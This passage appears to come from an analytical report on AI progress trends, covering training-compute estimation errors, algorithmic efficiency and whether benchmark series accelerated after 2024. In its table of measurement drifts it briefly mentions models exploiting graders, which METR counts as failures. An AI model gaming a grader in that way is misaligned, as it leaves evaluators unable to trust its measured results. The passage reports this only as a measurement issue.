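A forecaster in mid-2020 would also have made different predictions depending on the series used. Up to then, training compute had grown 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at the notable-model rate gives a largest training run of about 8 × 10²⁴ operations by March 2023, while the frontier rate gives about 7 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute lies between these figures.

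Epoch AI also notes that fourfold to fivefold annual growth in training compute from GPT-3 fits GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra well. This is weaker support than it seems, because neither developer published the model's training compute, so Epoch AI was comparing its trend with its own estimates.

### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of training compute. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude models' compute had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026).

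According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the limit covers all of a model's training, including the reinforcement learning after the first stage. The low totals therefore don't come from leaving out a growing part of training.

Outside estimates of training compute depend on assumptions that can be wrong. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov explains that an earlier estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Claude Opus 4 series assumed 8-bit arithmetic and rested partly on prices, profit margins and how efficiently chips serve the model. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov suspects that the company used 16-bit arithmetic, a smaller model and less training data for its size. If the true total is below 10²⁶, the earlier estimate was at least three times too high. A threefold error equals about 1.6 doublings, or about eight months of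 growth at the rate in Epoch AI's series.

A company's compute spending is a poor guide to the size of a single training run. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. That money also pays for serving customers and running experiments, so an outsider who assumes each training run grew as fast as the budget could easily overestimate its size.

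It is still unclear how much compute the largest models used. Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, which may not include the largest ones, and Nesov points out that the Mythos and Fable models could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The statement also doesn't change the figure for the largest run in Epoch AI's summary, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Correcting an estimate can also change which models belong on the chart. Epoch AI now defines frontier models as the top five by training compute at release, so an overestimate can wrongly place a model in this group. Correcting it would remove the model from the frontier series instead of lowering its point. A chart of "frontier" compute could then omit some of the strongest models, because high capability no longer requires the largest training run.

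The highest compute estimate, like the highest test score, tends to be too high. If ten training runs were equally large and their estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of one doubling, the highest estimate would be about 1.5 doublings too high on average. If developers of older models published exact figures, the earlier records would not have this error, and the move to secrecy would make the trend look steeper even if analysts' estimates were right on average.

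### How the errors reach algorithmic progress

Researchers also use compute estimates to measure algorithmic progress, which is how much more developers can achieve with the same training compute. If a newer model performs as well as an older one but took a sixth of the compute to train, its developer used compute six times as efficiently.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency, so it combines both sources of improvement. Suppose effective compute grew 144-fold over two years, measured by how much better the models became. Suppose also that the older model used 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and the newer one used 10²⁶, but analysts estimate that the newer one used 4 × 10²⁶.

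| | Correct figures | Newest model overestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in physical compute | 2-fold a year | 4-fold a year |
| Gain in efficiency | 6-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
| Share of progress from physical compute | 28% | 56% |

The overestimate cuts the apparent doubling time of physical compute from 12 months to six and halves the apparent yearly gain in efficiency. It also makes physical compute look like the main source of progress when it isn't. The share in the last row is the logarithm of growth in physical compute divided by the logarithm of growth in effective compute. If both models' compute were overestimated fourfold, none of these figures would change.

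The same happens when an analyst fits a trend to many models, with a formula such as

capability = a + b log C + g t

Suppose capability is modelled as a + b log C + gt, where C is training compute, t is the release date, and a, b and g are fitted constants. The logarithm of the compute needed for a given capability then falls by g/b each year. If the error in estimates of log C grows upward by e each year, the fit will give an efficiency gain of g/b − e instead. Overestimating compute growth by one doubling a year therefore lowers the estimate of algorithmic progress by one doubling a year.

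Ho and colleagues used their stitched index to measure capability and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or 2.6 doublings. They describe this as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. If their data overstated compute growth by one doubling a year, the true efficiency gain would be twelvefold a year. Kaplan's disclosure covers only models released after Ho and colleagues published in 2025, so it doesn't show that their data had this error. But it is a reason to check the estimates for the later models in their data.

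Other errors could make the sixfold figure too high. If developers train newer models more heavily on benchmark-like tasks, those models will reach a given score with less compute, and the fit will count the whole difference as algorithmic progress.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) question an earlier estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. When they removed major innovations from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they took from other studies added less than another factor of ten. Together these come to under 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

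They then trained models of several sizes and found that some innovations help more as compute grows. Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the kind used in modern language models. When they extrapolated this effect to large models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain. The disagreement is therefore less about frontier models than about small ones, for which progress was far slower than usually estimated.

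*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of the same effect. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network for each token, might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. Researchers would therefore report much more progress if they compared large models than if they compared small ones. Davidson expects the effect to matter less inside AI companies, because they probably measure their progress every few months and the scale of training changes little in that time.

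When gains depend on scale, there is no single correct way to divide them between compute and algorithms. The fourfold gain in Davidson's example requires both the new design and the larger run. This is a reason for caution about broad statements such as the estimate in Epoch AI's 2024 article that increases in scale account for about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years, though compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be right because they cover different periods. But overestimates of recent compute would make the role of scale look larger than it was.

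### Why the long-run slope is more secure

As with time horizons, an error of a given size matters less in a longer trend. From AlexNet to Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimates of training compute rise about a billionfold, or 30 doublings. The table shows how the trend would change if Grok 4 had used only a quarter of the estimated compute.

| First model | Doublings to Grok 4 | Doubling time | If Grok 4 used a quarter as much |
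|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 30.0 | 5.1 months | 5.5 months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10.7 | 5.8 months | 7.1 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4.6 | 6.0 months | 10.5 months |

The same fourfold error lengthens the estimated doubling time by about 7% when measured from AlexNet, but by about 75% when measured from GPT-4. These calculations use only the first and last models. In a trend fitted to many models, one bad estimate usually matters less, and independent errors partly cancel.

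The number of models counted as the frontier also makes little difference to the long-run growth rate. When Epoch AI tried every number from the top five to the top 20, growth in training compute since 2010 stayed between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year, which means compute doubled about every five months. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI obtained similar results with the top five, ten or 15 models and with starting years from 2017 to 2019.

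These checks can't detect an error that all recent estimates share, but such an error would have to be very large to change the long-run trend. If every estimate since 2023 were three times too high, that would account for only 1.6 of the 30 doublings since AlexNet. A shared error could still hide a recent change in the growth rate. If developers recently slowed the growth of their training runs and relied more on better algorithms, outsiders who assumed the earlier rate would miss the slowdown.

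## Did AI progress speed up after 2024?

Several charts of AI capability bend upwards in 2024, which could mean that AI began to improve faster. That conclusion holds only if the bend is more than noise and measurement drift is too small to have caused it. The charts must also be independent enough to confirm one another, and their scales must use units in which a change of speed is meaningful.

### Breaks in several series

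According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI describes this as a 90% acceleration and reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. It extended the index back to December 2021 to get a longer baseline, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

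Ho and colleagues had found nearly the same break on the scale they used before the index existed. On that scale, frontier models gained 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 a year after, which is 1.95 times as fast. Ho and colleagues compare this with a possible speedup in METR's first data, where the doubling time seemed to fall from seven months to four in 2024, which would be 1.75 times as fast.

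In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI left out models from before 2023 and fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The best reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models gained 6. The slower rate depends heavily on GPT-4, which scored so high that Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points almost a year later. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning score rose 5.8 points a year by the central estimate. The rate would be 8.6 if GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of that interval and 3.9 if it were at the top. All three rates are well below the reasoning models' 14 points a year.

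### How often a break appears by chance

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could tell a real acceleration from noise. They simulated models whose capability rose either at a constant rate or at a rate that changed suddenly, and benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. They generated noisy scores from these, fitted the index to the scores alone, and used a program to find the date that best divided the frontier into two straight lines. The program reported an acceleration if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

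When capability growth doubled for all models and the noise was moderate, the program detected the change within two or three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

In simulations with perfectly steady progress, the program also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. These false alarms are common partly because the program searches for the best date to split the record, and in a short, noisy record some date will usually separate a slow stretch from a fast one.

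Suppose someone gives a speed-up a 50% chance, and the method never misses a real one. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, one detection raises that probability to 72%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which then need other evidence. In the real data, the measured acceleration was 1.95 times, just below the threshold of 2 that they had chosen, but a cut-off that arbitrary shouldn't decide the question. Epoch AI adds that real accelerations may be gradual, while the simulations had a single sharp bend.

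### Predicting results the curve has not seen

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a harder test, which compares curves by how well they predict later results. For METR's time horizons, Epoch began with models released up to January 2024. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and measured how well each predicted the following six months. It then added the next model and repeated the process. A curve that bends only because it fits noise tends to do badly on such a test.

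The analysis compared trend lines on the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. On the first three, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

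Epoch AI got similar results with four ways of preparing the data. One fills in the days between releases, so that a cluster of releases isn't mistaken for faster progress. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the test supports a speed-up but can't determine its size. Moss similarly found that quite different growth shapes fit METR's data.

The analysts chose the winning curve's division into reasoning and non-reasoning models after seeing what happened, an advantage no forecaster had in early 2024. The division is also blurred because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, developers started using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and long written reasoning within a few months of each other. In the September update, every model released after GPT-4.5 counts as a reasoning model, so the label mostly reflects release date.

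Epoch AI's own scores suggest something changed before the first reasoning models arrived. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in less than 11 months to GPT-4.5. Developers may have been using some of the new training methods before they let models reason at length. The difference could also be due to chance, because the early models' scores have wide intervals.

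### A different date for each developer

The trend line on a chart of record-setting models can bend because one developer overtakes the others. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argued in late 2026 that this had happened. On this account, only OpenAI sped up in 2024, and its models then led for long enough that the industry's trend nearly matched OpenAI's. Anthropic had a similar speed-up in late 2025.

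The scores in Epoch AI's September table fit this account fairly well:

| Models | Period | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to August 2024 | 2.9 | 2 |
| OpenAI, o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro | September 2024 to April 2026 | 25.1 | 16 |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2023 to September 2025 | 27.4 | 12 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 15.6 | 22 |

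OpenAI's best score also jumped by almost 8 points in the five weeks between the August version of GPT-4o and o1-mini. Choosing endpoints where the trend appears to break exaggerates the contrasts, and the early scores are uncertain by several points. Still, Anthropic's scores show no jump like OpenAI's in September 2024.

Nostalgebraist suspects that both breaks have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, the two breaks are one speed-up that spread between companies, and it would be a mistake to combine them into a fourfold acceleration.

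METR's assessment of Anthropic offers a different explanation for the later break. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) summarises METR's finding that progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. METR guesses that AI's help with research caused most of the speedup. It also thinks other factors contributed in late 2025, but the published version leaves out the details.

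That finding depends on Anthropic's internal version of the index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that this version contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, but could not get a clear explanation of how the two differ. The trend also depends on which models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different sets of models. METR had rejected a one-time jump alone as an explanation of the data, but a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fit the points quite well, which would make the lasting speed-up less than a doubling.

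### How much drift a false speed-up needs

If the doubling time on a chart seems to fall from d₁ to d₂ months over a period of T months, the drift needed to produce the whole change, in doublings, is

T/d₂ − T/d₁

Over two years, a doubling time of four months instead of seven gives 24/4 − 24/7, or 2.57, extra doublings. To produce that speed-up alone, evaluators' methods would have to favour the newest models over the oldest by a factor of about six. A smaller claimed speed-up would require a much smaller bias.

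| Apparent doubling time after a true one of 7 months | Drift needed over two years | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months (40% faster) | 1.37 doublings | 2.6 |
| 4 months (75% faster) | 2.57 doublings | 5.9 |
| 3 months (133% faster) | 4.57 doublings | 24 |

The Capabilities Index needs a similar amount. Going from 8 to 15 points a year adds 14 points in two years. When the index launched, each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 points. At that rate, 14 points is 2.8 doublings, or a factor of seven.

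Here are the effects that evaluators have measured, with one calculated example in the last row:

| Change in measurement | Size in doublings | Can it steepen METR's trend? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the tokens, on AISI's cybersecurity tasks | about 2 | Little, because METR tries to give each model enough tokens to level off |
| Counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's exploits as successes | 0.5 | No, because METR counts them as failures |
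| METR's enlarged task suite, from GPT-4o to o3 | 0.9 | Yes, through the choice of tasks |
| METR's new platform, from GPT-4o to o3 on the enlarged suite | 0.3 | Yes, slightly |
| Correcting Claude Opus 4.6 for noisy human times and public tasks | 1.2 | Yes, for the newest models |
| Testing 20 models a year instead of five | 0.35 | Possibly |

Measurement drifts add up on a logarithmic scale when they act separately. For example, a larger token budget lets a model do more, while a lax grader passes work the model did not do. Together, the changes in the first two rows would add about 2.5 doublings to a series, almost exactly enough to make a seven-month doubling time look like a four-month one. Measurement drift can therefore be large enough to produce the entire apparent speed-up in a carelessly assembled series.

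METR's series largely avoids these two problems. The Redwood Research analysis described earlier also found that the doubling time since 2024 stayed close to three months when models had to finish tasks for a small fraction of what a human would cost, so rising budgets are an unlikely cause of the faster growth.

Other drifts in measurement overlap, so adding their effects together would count some of them twice. A better scaffold often helps by letting a model use more tokens productively, so part of its effect comes from a larger token budget. The correction for Opus 4.6 and the change of task suite both depend on a small number of long tasks and their estimated lengths. Noise in those tasks and estimates also accounts for some of the luck that puts a model at the top of the chart.

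Together, the enlarged suite, the new platform and wider testing account for about 1.6 doublings (a factor of three), which is well short of six but more than enough to produce a 40% speed-up. This total is also a high estimate, because METR ran GPT-4 and the later models it re-estimated on the same tasks and platform. The first two effects therefore show how much the slope depends on METR's choices, and they did not accumulate over time. Even on the original suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

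Adding the full correction for Opus 4.6 would raise the total to about 2.8 doublings. But that model came out in February 2026, and the bend was visible in METR's data long before then. Some drifts can also hide part of a speed-up. METR counts runs that exploit the grader as failures, its suite has had too few long tasks for the best models, and models that are hard to measure may be missing from the chart.

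Drift is harder to rule out for the Capabilities Index because many of its scores come from outside testers. Ho and colleagues note that these testers generally did not use the same scaffold for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.4 points from extended reasoning, which is less than a third of the 14 needed. Few people would call all of that gain spurious, since users can turn on the same setting.

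### Three series or one?

The evidence for a speed-up is much stronger if the Capabilities Index, METR's horizons and the mathematics index are independent measurements. If each series had a 38% chance of a false break, three independent series would all show one only about 5% of the time, while three copies of the same series would do so 38% of the time.

The three series are partly separate. METR's horizons are now one of the 59 benchmarks in the Capabilities Index, too small a share to make those two series agree by itself. Epoch AI's mathematics index overlaps more with the Capabilities Index, since both use FrontierMath and Mock AIME. All three series cover mostly programming and mathematics, so developers who concentrate on those subjects can change the slope of all three.

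It isn't a problem that the series test many of the same models, because a real improvement in those models should appear in every series at about the same time. But a shared measurement fault would also make the series change together. Lewis suggests that both main series join easier tests to harder ones near 2024, which may be such a fault. The agreement between the series therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

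Meng and colleagues found that newer models did better on hard competitive programming problems than their results on easier ones predicted. Because the analysis doesn't require a scaffold or link scores from different benchmarks, this result is useful evidence of a real change in the models. However, the analysis divides models into two groups and does not estimate a yearly rate.

### Can a stretched scale explain the bend?

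Lewis also objects that capability has no natural unit, so a bend in the index may come from the scale. Suppose a point above 130 takes half as much real improvement as a point below 130. Steady progress would then seem to double in speed once models passed 130, which the frontier did in mid-2024.

If the scale exaggerates gains above 130, it should do so for every developer whose models pass that score. Anthropic's scores provide a check, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet defines the 130 mark. In Epoch AI's September table, the company's best score rose by about 11 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by about 13 points a year from there to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate increased by about a fifth, far less than a doubling. This check is rough, because moving Claude 2 to either end of its 90% interval changes the earlier rate to 7 or 18 points a year, but it counts against the explanation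 that the scale simply exaggerates gains above 130.

The check does not rule out that the benchmarks favour one developer's strengths. It also can't show that a one-point gain represents the same increase in capability everywhere on the index. The scores are consistent with OpenAI having crossed a certain range of the index much faster than Anthropic did, but they don't measure how much capability that range represents.

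Forecast errors matter to anyone relying on a trend, whatever the points on the scale mean. Ho and colleagues projected the frontier's earlier trend forward from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They deliberately chose a bad time to forecast from, just before reasoning models spread.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a very different kind of series. Before a language model learns to follow instructions or reason, its developer trains it to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this. If a model gives each correct next token a probability pᵢ, then for a text of n tokens

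loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. Lower values of both are better. Neither depends on a pass mark, a scaffold or human completion times, and a model that predicts text almost perfectly can still improve a little.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If loss is calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before that date and about 14% a year after it.

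OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out set of its own code, so changes in the test set can't explain the bend, but other parts of the measurement may have changed.

Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can change the loss per token even when the model is equally good. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage of 250 tokens is 100, so its loss per token is 0.40. If a new tokenizer splits the passage into 240 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss per token of 0.417 and looks worse. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

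The tokenizer change came in 2024, so it can't have created a bend in 2026, but it could make the earlier slope look too flat. At 0.022 a year, loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and early 2026. If an uncorrected tokenizer change had hidden another 0.08, the true early rate would be twice as high, and the speedup would be 3.5-fold instead of sevenfold. The sevenfold ratio is sensitive to such errors because the early rate it divides by is so small.

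The training data also changed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models by benchmark scores rather than by loss on one fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. In small training runs, better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. If OpenAI's newer training data contain more code similar to OpenAI's own, loss on that code would fall faster than loss on other text. The models would really be better at predicting code, but the fall in loss would be a poor measure of general progress.

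Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a change in the training objective can also make perplexity a less reliable measure of capability. They give the extreme case of a capable model that never writes the letter Z, whose perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worried the shape of OpenAI's graph could be an artefact, but doubts that it is. OpenAI says that the held-out text is short. This makes the results less general, but because every model predicts the same passages, it affects comparisons between models less than it would if each had its own sample.

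### Catching up or speeding up?

Even if the loss figures are sound, they may show a company making up for lost time. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Suppose a company normally gains one unit a year. It gains nothing for two years, then gains 2.5 units in the next six months, which is the two it missed plus the usual half. Its rate in those six months is five units a year, but its average over the full two and a half years is still one unit a year.

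Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. This supports the catch-up explanation, because OpenAI had already reached that loss with a larger model more than a year earlier. A chart of the lowest loss to date would show a drop in early 2025, a long pause and then further progress, which is a less sudden change than the two fitted lines suggest. If the catch-up explanation is right, the recent gains are still real, but there is less reason to expect them to continue at the same rate.

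Loss provides little evidence of a break in 2024, because it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the index and METR's horizons sped up over the same years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in response to Pachocki, also stresses that loss leaves out this second stage of training. Progress could therefore have sped up in 2024 despite the flat loss curve, if the speed-up came from what developers did after pretraining.

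| Series | Slower rate | Faster rate | Date of the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index, all frontier models | about 8 points a year | about 15 | April 2024 |
| METR's time horizons | – | 40% faster | October 2024 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | fell 0.022 a year | fell 0.156 a year | February 2026 |
| WeirdML | steady | steady | none found |

The 2026 break in loss did not produce a clear second break in the index either. In data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the reasoning frontier was still rising in a straight line. The best score in mid-August was 162.5, two points below the line but within the range Epoch AI expected. By November it was 174, near the top of the range that the old line implied. But Epoch AI had switched the index to a Bayesian model on 4 November, according to its *Our latest work*. Testing for a second speed-up therefore first requires recalculating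 the earlier scores with the new method.

### Speed on tasks that a program can check

Only one of Epoch AI's four measures, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there did not speed up because developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If so, the acceleration is real but depends on the kind of work and how much freedom a model has to do it. This also fits AISI's finding that the trend is steeper with a larger token budget.

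WeirdML by itself is weak evidence for this, because it has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so a modest break could easily go unnoticed. But Epoch AI gives a broader reason for caution. The three measures that sped up all consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, so developers can reward a model automatically during training. OpenAI's loss series doesn't extend the evidence much beyond these fields, since its test text is code.

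Discoveries in mathematics, where a program can often check the proof, don't show whether AI progress sped up after 2024. But a discovery doesn't depend on a benchmark's tasks or scale, so it can show a large gain that didn't come from a change of test.

A single discovery can't show how fast ability is rising. Even if ability rises steadily, models can fail at a problem for years and then succeed, which looks as sudden as a jump in ability would. Counting discoveries per month would show a rate over time, and in August 2026 METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs of acceleration. But such counts can rise even if the models stay the same, because after the first successes more people try AI on more open problems and spend more on each.

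There is too little data on work that needs human judgment to show whether progress sped up, slowed or stayed at the same pace. METR's verbal ratings of models on its evaluation-design task cover only two points in time, and detecting a change in speed requires at least three, on a scale with consistent steps.
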